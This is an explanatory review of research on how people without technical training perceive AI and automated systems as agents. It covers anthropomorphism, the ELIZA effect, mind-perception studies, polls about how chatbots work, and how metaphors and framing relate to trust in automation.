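# How people without technical training understand AI and automated systems as agents, and how this affects trust in automated decisions

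## What it means to see a machine as an agent

People without technical training often describe automated systems as if they had minds. They say a chatbot knows things, a video feed wants their attention, or a car made a decision. Psychologists have studied this habit since the 1940s. It matters more now that machines steer cars and sort job applications, because how people understand a system may affect whether they trust it, follow it or blame it when something goes wrong.

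A pedestrian who crosses in front of a stopped driverless car might later tell a friend, "It saw me and decided to wait." "Saw me" implies that the car's sensors detected the pedestrian and that the car stopped for that reason. This may be true, or the car may have stopped for a red light. "Decided" implies intention, meaning that the car could have done something else and chose to wait, perhaps for the pedestrian's sake. It also hints at responsibility. The pedestrian gives the car a little credit for waiting and, if it had driven on, might have blamed the car and forgotten the company that runs it. The pedestrian can be right that the car detected them and still be wrong to hold it responsible.

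### The vocabulary

An agent is something that pursues goals by choosing its own actions. Companies also use the term "AI agents" to sell chatbots that can browse the web or run code. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, prefer the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while people set its objectives and limits.

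Perceived agency is how far a person thinks a machine can plan, decide and control itself, whether or not the machine is actually an agent. Perceived experience is how far the person thinks it can feel, for example pain or pleasure. Our pedestrian credits the car with some agency but probably no experience. Anthropomorphism is the broader habit of attributing human qualities, especially a mind, to something that is not human.

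The "intentional stance" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. A chess player who thinks a program "wants to protect its queen" can predict its next move more easily than one who tries to trace its code, and doesn't need a view on whether the program really wants anything.

A mental model is a person's working picture of what a system is and how it will behave. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* that people can hold several at once, such as a general one of "AI" and a specific one of ChatGPT. Even with a crude mental model, people can predict a system's behaviour well enough for everyday tasks such as crossing a road. AI literacy, by contrast, is objective knowledge of how AI works. Researchers measure it with a test because someone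 who uses a chatbot every day may feel well informed but know very little about it.

### Shapes, a chatbot and a polite audience

People talk about minds with very little prompting. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a door in its side. The students were asked only to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". All the others saw living beings, mostly people (two saw birds), and 19 wrote a connected story, commonly about two men and a woman.

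Heider and Simmel then asked a second group, of 36, what kind of person the large triangle was. All but one used words like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". A third group, of 44 students, watched the film backwards. Their stories varied much more, although all but two students still described human actions. Heider and Simmel also asked this group what kind of person each shape was, which pushed the students toward such descriptions. The first group is better evidence, because nobody had suggested to them that the shapes were people.

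Nothing in the experiment suggests that the students believed triangles hold grudges. A story is a convenient way to report on a film, and Heider and Simmel themselves used words like "fight" and "chases" in their list of scenes because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated.

Belief becomes relevant with ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum developed at MIT between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* calls it the first chatbot. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* how the program worked. It scanned a typed sentence for keywords, took the one with the highest rank, and applied a rule attached to that keyword. One such rule can turn any sentence of the form "I am X" into "How long have you been X", whatever X means. If the sentence contained no keyword, the program printed a stock remark such as "Please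 go on", or sometimes reused something the user had typed earlier. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist who hears about a boat ride can reply "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. The patient assumes that the question has a purpose. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and attributed to the program knowledge, insight and reasoning that, by Weizenbaum's account, they had supplied themselves. Weizenbaum also reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he gave no count and described no procedure, so this evidence is anecdotal. Researchers now call it the "ELIZA effect" when people read more understanding into a program than its mechanism justifies.

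Weizenbaum also argued that once someone describes a program's inner workings plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away". This is an early form of the common assumption that people see minds in machines because they do not know how the machines work.

Experiments by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass at Stanford in the 1990s count against this view, at least in its simple form. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) describes a test with 22 people who all used computers daily, many of whom wrote programs. Each person sat alone at a computer that displayed twenty facts about Americans in plain text, gave a short test, and then displayed a message praising its own performance. Half of the participants evaluated the session on the same computer, while the other half answered identical questions on another computer across the room.

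Participants who evaluated a computer on that same computer gave higher ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, such as "accurate" and "friendly", than those who answered on a second computer. Their ratings also varied less. People respond similarly when a teacher asks them how the lesson went. Yet when the experimenters later explained that they had predicted politeness, every participant denied being polite to a computer. Reeves and Nass found the same pattern when they replaced the second computer with a paper questionnaire, and again when the computers used recorded speech. When they asked participants whether they had been thinking of the programmer, none said they had, and those who used two computers assumed that one programmer was responsible for both.

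This line of work is called "computers are social actors". Its claim is that all people respond socially to media, automatically and without noticing. An experiment with eleven people in each half is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Pauketat and colleagues note that later research suggests the response may depend on how new the technology is.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether to call this result anthropomorphism. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) described it as anthropomorphism among "computer-sophisticated individuals", but four years later Reeves and Nass rejected the word because their participants did not believe that computers have feelings. The later position seems more careful, because a person can treat a machine as a social partner while sincerely believing it is only circuits. Researchers who gave that person a questionnaire about beliefs would reach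 a different conclusion from those who recorded the person's behaviour.

### Agency and experience

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports an online survey of 2,040 people on what people attribute to something when they see it as having a mind. The survey covered 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet, and 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or planning. Each version of the survey asked people to compare all 78 possible pairs of characters on one capacity or one personal judgment. For example, one comparison was whether a five-year-old girl is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee.

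Gray and colleagues then used factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies which ratings rise and fall together, and found two dimensions. The first, which they named experience, included eleven capacities, among them hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness, and accounted for 88% of the variation. The second, agency, included the other seven: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Agency accounted for only 8%, but it reflected differences that experience did not. God, for instance, scored high on agency and low on experience.

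The two dimensions were associated with different moral judgments. Respondents judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death. Their answers correlated strongly with perceived agency, which includes the ability to plan (0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match), and only weakly with perceived experience, which includes the ability to feel (0.22). Reluctance to harm a character showed the reverse pattern, with correlations of 0.85 for experience and 0.26 for agency.

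These correlations run across 13 characters, only one of them a machine, so they cannot establish that people will blame a car more if they think it plans. *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) calls it premature to conclude that people divide mental life in two. The paper argues that the two dimensions may capture how people tell different kinds of beings apart rather than how they think about the mind itself.

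People also tend to infer one dimension from another. In four experiments with 2,702 participants, Pauketat and colleagues described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), as sentient (able to sense and feel), as both, or as neither. Autonomy did more to make the AI seem threatening, while sentience did more to increase moral consideration for it. But participants who read that the AI was sentient also saw it as more autonomous, and this effect was stronger than the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience.

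### Trust and reliance

Engineers came to similar questions through accidents. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for about a day and ran aground because its automated navigation had malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake, rejecting automated controllers and losing their benefits. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes both cases and gave the field its standard vocabulary. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when there is uncertainty and the person has something to lose. "Agent" here loosely means any automation that acts on someone's behalf. Researchers usually measure this trust by questionnaire.

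Reliance means acting on a system's output, whether or not one reports trusting it. Lee and See write that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. For example, a driver who distrusts a navigation app because it once led her into a closed road may still take every turn it gives when she is late in an unfamiliar city. Her questionnaire answers would indicate low trust, while the app's log would show that she relied on it completely. An operator may also trust a system but leave it off because switching it on takes too long.

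How much people trust or rely on a system doesn't establish whether it deserves that trust. Lee and See use "calibration" to describe how well a person's trust matches what the automation can actually do. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability. Trust above that level is overtrust, which encourages people to rely on a system where it fails, and trust below it is distrust, which leads them to reject help that works. A person's trust can also be right on average but wrong in particular situations. If a car's lane-keeping works well on motorways and badly at roadworks, a driver who trusts it moderately in both places trusts it too little on motorways and too much at roadworks.

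### How much of the driving the car does

Who is supposed to be driving a car depends on which automated features are in use. The usual scale, from the engineering association SAE International (2021), sorts driving features into levels from 0 to 5. At level 2, called partial automation, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the human driver must supervise constantly and step in whenever safety requires it. At level 3, the feature drives, but the person must take over on request. Features at levels 4 and 5 never require anyone to take over. Level 4 features work only under limited conditions, such as within one city, while level 5 features work everywhere.

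A robotaxi that operates in a single city is at level 4. For questions of trust and blame, it is fully automated because no human driver is responsible for supervising it, although SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014) reserved the phrase "full automation" for level 5. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, offers an easier test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." The guide adds that the levels describe features, not whole vehicles. A pedestrian watching a car stop may be unable to tell which feature is on, or whether a human braked.

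### Written rules and learned ones

ELIZA ran on rules that a person had written. Anyone with the script could find the line that produced a given reply, so "somebody programmed it to say that" was an accurate description.

In machine learning, engineers set up a model with a very large number of adjustable values and run it on examples. A training procedure gradually changes the values to reduce the model's errors. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and often nobody can state it afterwards. The language model behind a modern chatbot learns in this way to predict the next piece of a text, and its developers usually train it further towards answers that people rate highly. The developers shape its general behaviour but do not write its individual replies. Many products combine learned parts with hand-written ones. A chatbot may also look up information on the web, but otherwise it computes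 its answer from the learned values rather than retrieving a stored one.

Those values can encode more than which phrases tend to go together. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and altering that representation changed the model's behaviour. "Database" and "script" are therefore poor descriptions of such a model, though the experiment doesn't settle whether it understands anything in the human sense.

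## How non-experts describe AI and automated systems

When pollsters offer a choice of explanations for how a chatbot answers, most Americans choose a database or a script. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults about AI. They made their data public, and Punya Mishra's blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyzes it. The survey included a question about what a chatbot is doing when it responds to a prompt. Of the respondents, 45% said it was looking up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it was following a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a human in the background was writing each answer. Only 28% said, correctly, that it was guessing the next words from patterns it had learned.

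Regular users did no better, with 27% giving the right answer and 44% choosing the database. But frequent users and college graduates did do better when the pollsters asked how AI learns to write. Overall, 39% knew that it learns from huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written rules for it, as they had for ELIZA, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Gen Z respondents were the most likely to be right, and older people tended to choose the programmers' rules. Perhaps people learn from the news that chatbots are trained on text, but nothing on the screen shows them how a chatbot produces a reply.

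### What the poll could not pick up

None of these wrong answers describes a machine that is an agent. Databases and scripts don't pursue goals, and the 6% who suspected a hidden human had a human agent in mind.

The poll is good evidence that most people do not know how a chatbot produces text, but it provides very little information about how many Americans see chatbots as agents. None of the four answers resembled "it thinks about the question and decides what to say". Someone who believes that had to choose another answer, perhaps the database, since a thinking machine might also look things up.

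The four answers also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for "don't know". Many people would have needed that option. When Quinnipiac University (2025) asked Americans how much they knew about AI, 25% of baby boomers and 38% of the generation before them answered "hardly anything", compared with 10% of Gen Z. People who know so little will guess if they must choose, and the wording can steer them, since "looking up the exact answer" sounds like what computers do, while "guessing" sounds like an odd description of a machine that has just given a correct answer.

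Another question in the Searchlight poll, about what it means for an AI to hallucinate, shows how this can happen. 51% of respondents knew that it means making things up, but 21% chose the answer that the AI "creates images in its mind", and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. The first wrong answer attributes a mind to the machine, but it is also close to the ordinary meaning of "hallucinate". Someone who had never heard the technical term could choose it from the word alone, without any opinion about whether AI has a mind.

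"It looks things up" is also partly true of chatbots that search the web, and researchers who write knowledge tests now have to allow for this. The test in *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts methods for studying the inside of AI models to non-experts, is about a chatbot "that cannot search the web or use other lookup tools". The database answer is plainly wrong only with that condition. The Searchlight question, as Mishra reports it, had no such condition, so some of the 45% may have been describing a web search they had watched a chatbot do.

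Mishra argues that people who imagine a chatbot drawing on a database are likely to trust it too much, because they assume its answers are verified facts. This is plausible, but the post gives no figures on whether people who chose the database trusted chatbots more than others did. The belief also doesn't have to lead to too much trust, since a person can think of a database as out of date or full of errors.

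### What comes to mind first

For *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 to name, in a few words, the first type of AI that came to mind. It offered no list of answers, to avoid suggesting any. When researchers sorted the replies into categories, chatbots were the most common at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%, including films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Another 7% mentioned images and videos, 6% generative AI or language models, and 3% search engines.

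In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), driverless cars and AI agents each came to mind first for fewer than 0.5% of adults. People who answer a survey about "AI" are therefore mostly thinking of something that produces text, and their answers may not apply to vehicles. For example, a person could believe that ChatGPT is a database and that a robotaxi makes decisions, without noticing any conflict.

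The use of AI for search helps explain why the database picture is so common. In the same survey, 49% of adults said they used chatbots. Of those users, 86% said they used them to search for information, and only 8% for companionship. Sixty percent of all adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Many people now see AI answers where they used to see a list of web pages, so it makes sense that they would think of AI as a kind of search engine.

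A first association is weak evidence of how someone understands AI. People who write "ChatGPT" name a product without revealing how they think it works, and those who write "Terminator" may be joking or recalling the most vivid example of something they have never used. "Other" made up 16% of the replies, and no answer made up 8%.

What people read or see before a question can influence their answers, even when the question is open. Until 2026, Pew Research Center introduced AI to its respondents as something "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", which already compares machines with people. The February 2026 survey dropped this definition. In the survey for *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), by contrast, participants read a definition of "AI agent" and looked at pictures of chatbots and robots before they wrote anything. This was reasonable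 because many participants might not have known the term, but the researchers warn against treating the answers as entirely unprompted.

The way a question describes AI can also change the answer. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), 1,087 US adults recorded spoken answers. The firm, which sells this method, argues that multiple-choice questions oversimplify what people think. Respondents leaned against AI in warfare when asked about it generally, but a plurality were in favour when the question described AI processing targeting data in Iran. In answering the Iran question, they distinguished between AI that analyses information and AI that makes decisions. Respondents seem able to think of AI in both ways, and the question helped determine which one they used.

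### Twenty metaphors

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of descriptions in people's own words. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers recruited about 1,000 Americans a month, for twelve months, through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. They asked each person for "the best metaphor for how AI works", in the form "AI is like ... because ...", and told them that accuracy was not the point.

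The researchers removed replies that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, which left almost 11,800 metaphors. A program grouped those with similar meanings into 50 clusters, and the researchers merged these by hand into 20 "dominant metaphors" covering 10,629 replies. The most common were a tool, a brain and a search engine, each with about a tenth of the replies.

Cheng and colleagues did not divide their 20 metaphors into agents and non-agents, but their counts make a rough division possible.

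| What people compared AI to | Metaphors and number of replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, places, plants and forces | Tool (1,233), search engine (1,029), computer (858), library (610), force that shapes the future (581), mirror (419), synthesizer of ideas (411), lifeform such as a tree (229), unexplored realm (200) | 52% |
| A brain | Brain (1,187) | 11% |
| People, animals and other characters | Assistant (941), robot (886), genie (498), child (419), teacher (356), friend (286), animal (210), god (141), folklore character (78), thief (57) | 36% |

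The boundaries between the groups are blurry. For example, the library group includes some librarians, and the synthesizer group includes some painters. Even so, about half of the replies compare AI to something that is clearly not an agent, and about a third compare it to something that acts. This second share is much larger than the Searchlight poll might suggest, which must be partly because participants could write what they liked.

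### Scoring a metaphor for human-likeness

The researchers also measured how human each metaphor made AI sound, using an existing method based on pronouns. English speakers use "he" or "she" for people and usually "it" for things, so the pronoun that fits a sentence suggests whether the sentence is about a person or a thing.

Take the reply "a teacher". The program first turns it into a full sentence, "AI is a teacher", and then hides the word "AI". Next, a language model called RoBERTa, which learned from large amounts of text to fill in missing words, estimates how probable each pronoun is in the gap. "He is a teacher" is a much more likely sentence than "It is a teacher". The program adds the probabilities of "he" and "she", divides the sum by the probability of "it", and takes the logarithm:

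score = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

To illustrate with invented numbers, if the model gives "he" 3%, "she" 1% and "it" 2%, the ratio is 2 and the score is about 0.7. For "AI is a calculator", the model might give "he" and "she" a combined 0.1% and "it" 10%, so the ratio is 0.01 and the score is about −4.6. Metaphors with a score above zero count as human-like, and the researchers calculated the percentage of human-like metaphors for each month.

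This measure captures whether a metaphor sounds like a description of a person, not how much agency people perceive in AI. "AI is like a baby" would probably count as human-like, although few people think babies plan much. Someone who wrote "AI is like a brain" may have meant that AI thinks, but that metaphor would probably not count.

By this measure, human-likeness rose by 34% over the study. Participants became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or a search engine. The researchers also scored how warm and competent each metaphor made AI sound by comparing its meaning with words that people associate with those qualities. Warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%.

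Each month's figures come from different people, and the mix of participants changed. In the first month 74% were white and 49% were women, compared with 56% and 58% in February 2024. Cheng and colleagues also found that women and people of colour chose more human-like metaphors than men and white people did. Some of the rise may therefore be due to the change in participants, although the shift from "computer" to "friend" also fits the spread of chatbots during those months.

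### Who chose which metaphor, and who trusted AI

Groups that used more human-like metaphors for AI did not always trust it more. Participants of colour used more of these metaphors than white participants, especially gods and genies, and also trusted AI more. The same was true of older participants compared with younger ones. Women and non-binary people also used more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less, which suggests that seeing AI as human-like is not enough to produce trust. Human-like metaphors can be negative, as when AI is described as a thief. The metaphors women and non-binary people used portrayed AI as less warm and less competent than men's did, which may matter more for trust.

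The researchers tested how well the metaphors predicted trust by adding information to a statistical model in three steps. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI and the date of the survey together accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding which of the 20 metaphors a person had chosen accounted for another 3 percentage points, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence accounted for 6 more, for a total of 21%. How often someone used AI was the best single predictor, followed closely by warmth and competence, and more distantly by human-likeness. People who described AI as a thief trusted it less than others did, and people who described it as a brain or a god trusted it more.

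Almost four-fifths of the variation remains unexplained, although the abstract calls this strong prediction. Some of the explained part may be circular, because a person who compares AI to "a wise old friend" has already expressed a favourable opinion of it and can be expected to agree that it is accurate and safe. The order of the questions could have added to this, since everyone wrote a metaphor before rating their trust. The study recorded what people said about AI in general and did not require anyone to rely on an AI's answer.

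Some of the automatic scores for individual replies are also odd. One participant wrote that AI was a computer predicting the next word without understanding, which is close to the answer counted as correct in the Searchlight poll. The program scored this reply as warm and incompetent, and it scored "It grinds my gears" as warm. Errors like these may partly cancel out over thousands of replies, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on small differences.

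### Does a metaphor state a belief?

Some participants plainly meant their comparisons literally, such as one who said AI was like a search engine "because that's all it actually is". Others plainly did not, such as anyone who compared AI to a fairy godmother. Most replies fall somewhere in between, and we can't tell from the metaphor alone how literally it was meant.

The reason someone gives for a metaphor often helps show what they mean by it. In *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, a study of how pupils see generative AI, one pupil compared it to a psychologist because it analyses what people tell it. Another compared it to a human because it finds solutions to problems, and a third to a friend because it is always there. All three sound like agents, and a researcher counting metaphors would record them that way. But the reasons are about what the system does for the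 pupil. Someone could also say that a torch is always there without believing that it has feelings.

The stories that Heider and Simmel's students told about triangles raise the same difficulty, since they may not show what the students believed. Asking people for a metaphor adds to the difficulty, because it tells them to compare AI to something it is not. The metaphors are therefore best read as evidence of which comparisons come easily to people, and those comparisons may guide what people expect of a system. To find out what people believe, researchers would also have to ask them directly, as they do in surveys about AI consciousness.

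### The feed that nobody seemed to be sorting

In all of these surveys, researchers told people that there was an AI to describe. But people often don't know that a system is making choices. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. All but one used the site at least once a day, and Facebook's algorithm was choosing which of their friends' posts to show them.

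The researchers asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a public post, and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. They also asked whether participants ever missed posts they would have liked to see, and why. They did not mention an algorithm at first because that would have revealed that one existed. From the answers, they judged that 25 of the 40 participants (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed.

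Those 25 thought they had missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Participants also often concluded that a friend had decided to exclude them, and the remark in the paper's title about not being "really that close" to someone reflects that kind of conclusion. They were right that something had kept the post from them, but unlike the pedestrian who credits a car with a decision, they credited a person with a selection that Facebook's software had made.

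The researchers then showed each participant two columns, one with everything their friends had posted and one with only the posts that had appeared in their feed. People who had not known about the filter were surprised and angry at first, especially when the missing posts came from family or close friends. By the end of the session, most participants were satisfied with their feeds' content. When the researchers wrote to them two to six months later, most were about as satisfied as before the study, but they used Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it.

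Few of the 15 who did know had learned it from other people or the news. Most had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others and worked out that something must be choosing what they saw. Researchers call such explanations "folk theories", and people act on them whether or not they are correct. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research on teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed that Facebook ranked commercial words higher. Other users blocked new mothers because they assumed the mothers posted too many baby pictures, but the pictures appeared often because they were popular.

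A sample of 40 people from one part of Illinois is too small and too local to show how many Facebook users were unaware that software filtered their feeds, even in 2015. The researchers set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and income to match the country, but 21 of the 40 studied or worked at the University of Illinois. Since then, people have begun to talk often about "the algorithm", so the figure is probably out of date for social media. People could easily make the same mistake wherever software filters something without their knowledge. For instance, a job applicant who never hears back may assume that a manager read the application.

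### The people whom online panels miss

People who sign up to a website to answer questionnaires for money are already comfortable with computers. Cheng and colleagues describe their sample as nationally representative, but the details in their appendix seem inconsistent with that. About two-thirds of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and only 8% had no education beyond high school. People aged 65 and over made up 2.7% of the first month's sample and 0.5% of September's, whereas 22% of adults in Pew's survey said they were retired. The metaphor study's finding that "older" people trust AI more is based on comparing people of about 38 and over with younger ones, so it has almost no bearing on pensioners.

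Pew Research Center reaches more of the people missing from such panels because it interviews some respondents by telephone, and its results suggest that reaching them matters. It found that 51% of US adults do not use chatbots. Among these non-users, 29% said that not knowing how was a major reason, and 26% said it was a minor one. People who do not know how to use chatbots may have no settled picture of them for a survey to record.

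The gap is wider outside the United States, and small field studies have to fill it. In *It cannot do all of my work* (2021), Okolo, Kamath and colleagues interviewed 21 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh, India, in the summer of 2020, by phone because of the pandemic. These workers, usually women, have basic medical training and visit families where doctors rarely go. The researchers sent each of them a two-and-a-half-minute Hindi video in which a colleague scans a sick baby with a phone and an AI app diagnoses pneumonia. They made one version with an enthusiastic mother and another with a suspicious one, so that the video would not simply prompt praise.

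The health workers knew very little about AI, and they often pictured how the app worked by assuming that its intelligence was the same as a human's. Many thought it had more expertise than they did, and some expected it to diagnose every disease accurately, even though the video mentioned that it sometimes made mistakes. They were not especially worried about losing their jobs to it and imagined working with it as a team.

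The health workers knew little about AI, and they described something like an agent and trusted it. Low knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because many of the Americans in the Searchlight poll also misunderstood how AI works but chose a database. People may compare an unfamiliar system to the familiar thing whose job it does. A chatbot that answers typed questions resembles a search engine, while an app that examines a baby and names an illness resembles a doctor. The two studies differ in too many other ways to test this, including the country, the year and the fact that only the poll offered a database as an answer.

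The interviews also have limits. The health workers were recruited through a local organisation that trains them, and only those who expressed interest took part. None of them had used the app, so they were expressing trust in something they had only watched on a phone. They also planned to defer to it less than their praise suggested. They felt able to tell when it was wrong, and said they would correct it by repeating the scan until it gave the diagnosis they believed in. A health worker who did that would be relying on her own judgment and using the app to confirm it.

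Later research with the same kind of workers has focused on whether explanations help. Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *If it is easy to understand then it will have value*, had community health workers try a prototype for predicting jaundice in newborns and interviewed them about its explanations. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a study of an AI chatbot for training health workers in rural India, reviews this line of research and reports that community health workers widely misread even simple visual explanations of a diagnosis. It also warns that they may defer to an AI's output when it is wrong. That seems at odds with the plan to repeat the scan until it gave the expected answer. Only a study of health workers using such an app with real patients could show which they would do.

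## What makes a machine look like an agent

The Indian health workers who pictured a diagnosis app as thinking like a human used what they knew about people to make sense of something unfamiliar. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) include this habit in a general theory of anthropomorphism in *On seeing human*. They argue that people more readily see human qualities in a thing when knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to fit, when they want to understand and predict the thing, and when they lack company.

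### Knowledge, control and company

People without technical training know much more about people than about software, so when a chatbot does something puzzling, they have little else to go on. The theory therefore predicts that they will see more human qualities in a chatbot than an engineer will. But they can also compare a machine with other familiar things. Most Americans in the Searchlight poll did not know how a chatbot produces text, and many of them compared it to a database.

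Psychologists call the wish to predict and control one's surroundings "effectance motivation", a concept that Waytz's chapter *Making meaning by seeing human* traces back to 1959. Attributing human motives to a system can help people predict what it will do. A driver whose navigation app sends her down a side street can guess that it "wants to avoid the traffic" and expect it to bring her back to the main road later. A system will surprise people more often if they do not know how it works, so they probably attribute motives to it more often too. But a programmer whose own code behaves unexpectedly also wants to predict and control it.

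The wish for company may lead people to see human qualities in machines, whether or not they have technical knowledge. Epley and colleagues reported a link between loneliness and this tendency in 2008, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism* describes a larger study that found it again. Participants read about four gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls off the nightstand when it rings, and lonelier people attributed more human traits to them. Thinking about a loved one weakened this tendency.

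Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the 2008 research in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* and could not confirm the link. They used the original gadgets, which may have seemed dated by then. In *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter #7*, they accept that this might have contributed to the failed replication, but point out that critics can object whether replicators keep old materials or update them. Because the evidence is divided, loneliness is a weak explanation for why so many people describe chatbots as agents.

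Culture also seems to influence which human qualities people see in machines. Freire and colleagues describe research in which people looked at examples of humans interacting with robots and judged how plausible various interpretations were. East Asian participants with stronger animist beliefs, such as the belief that objects can have spirits, were more inclined to attribute thought to the robots, but not emotion. Western participants with stronger animist beliefs were more inclined to attribute emotion, but not thought.

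### Movement

Whether people describe a machine as an agent depends on the machine as well as on their loneliness and culture. Movement alone can be enough, as it was for the students who watched Heider and Simmel's film of moving triangles. Students who saw the film backwards told much more varied stories about the same shapes, so the particular movements must have shaped the stories. Freire and colleagues report that in later experiments, simple patterns of motion also gave people an impression of life and purpose. Pauketat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people attributed more capacity to feel after watching unspecified things move towards goals on a screen.

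One explanation for why people see machines as agents comes from the psychology of religion. Justin Barrett proposed that humans have a "hyperactive agency detection device", a tendency to detect agents where there are none. Evolution would have favoured this tendency because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator wastes a little time, while missing a real predator can be fatal. This would explain why machines seem like agents so quickly, even to people who know they are not. However, claims about what helped our distant ancestors survive are hard to test, and this one is little help in predicting which machines will seem like agents today.

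### Fluent language

Descartes thought that using words appropriately in any situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought. This rule was workable for centuries because no machine could do it. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever, whom Freire and colleagues discuss, argue that the impression of talking to an agent soon disappears with the early chatbot ELIZA but survives with a modern chatbot.

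Freire and colleagues call this impression "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They suggest that knowing a chatbot is a program may not prevent it. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a 2026 review, gives the example of a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's conversational system LaMDA was sentient, partly because it could discuss emotions and morality. Google rejected the claim, which came from someone with more technical knowledge than most people.

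*AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes a survey about dialogue from language models, in which displays of emotion and self-reflection did more to make a model seem conscious than apparent knowledge did. The review gives "I might be wrong" as an example of self-reflection and adds that references to a personal past have a similar effect. A company could therefore make a chatbot seem more conscious by changing its phrasing, without making it more capable.

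The same cue also made the model seem more conscious to some respondents and less conscious to others, a difference that an average across respondents would hide. Perhaps some readers take "I might be wrong" as a sign of self-awareness, while others have seen the phrase so often that it sounds mechanical.

### The role a system is given

What people are told about a system also affects how they respond to it. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that AI-written conversation created more closeness than conversation with humans, but only when it was labelled as written by a human. Closeness is not the same as perceived agency, but the result shows that people respond to the label as well as to fluent language.

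Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, directly tested the effect of a role. In November 2024, they recruited 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI or computer science. About a quarter watched no video, and the others watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions.

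The researchers based the videos on Dennett's distinction between ways of explaining a complex system. The machine video explained the mechanisms language models use to produce text, the tool video covered the tasks they are good for, and the companion video took the intentional stance, describing them as possible social partners with intentions. All three had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and short explanation of how language models learn from data.

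Participants then rated language models from 1 to 7 on each of 40 mental capacities. The researchers used factor analysis to sort the capacities into three groups.

| Capacities | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as knowing and remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, a group that also included intentions, free will and self-awareness | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, meaning bodily states | 1.14 | 1.12 |

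The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each and left the physiological ones unchanged. The effect remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers had apparently done more than repeat what it told them and had drawn further conclusions about what a companion must be like. But their average rating for emotional capacities stayed close to the bottom of the scale, so the video did not persuade most of them that language models have feelings.

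The machine video explained how language models generate text, yet its viewers attributed about as much mind to the models as people who had watched no video. Weizenbaum thought people saw minds in chatbots mainly because they did not know how the programs worked. If so, the video should have lowered the ratings. It did make viewers more positive about language models and more confident in using them. Five minutes may be too short to change a mental model, but it was long enough for the companion video to have an effect.

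The tool video produced the highest trust in the models' answers, at 4.77 out of 7, and the companion video the lowest, at 4.31. The group that attributed the most mind to language models therefore trusted them less than the group that had seen them presented as tools.

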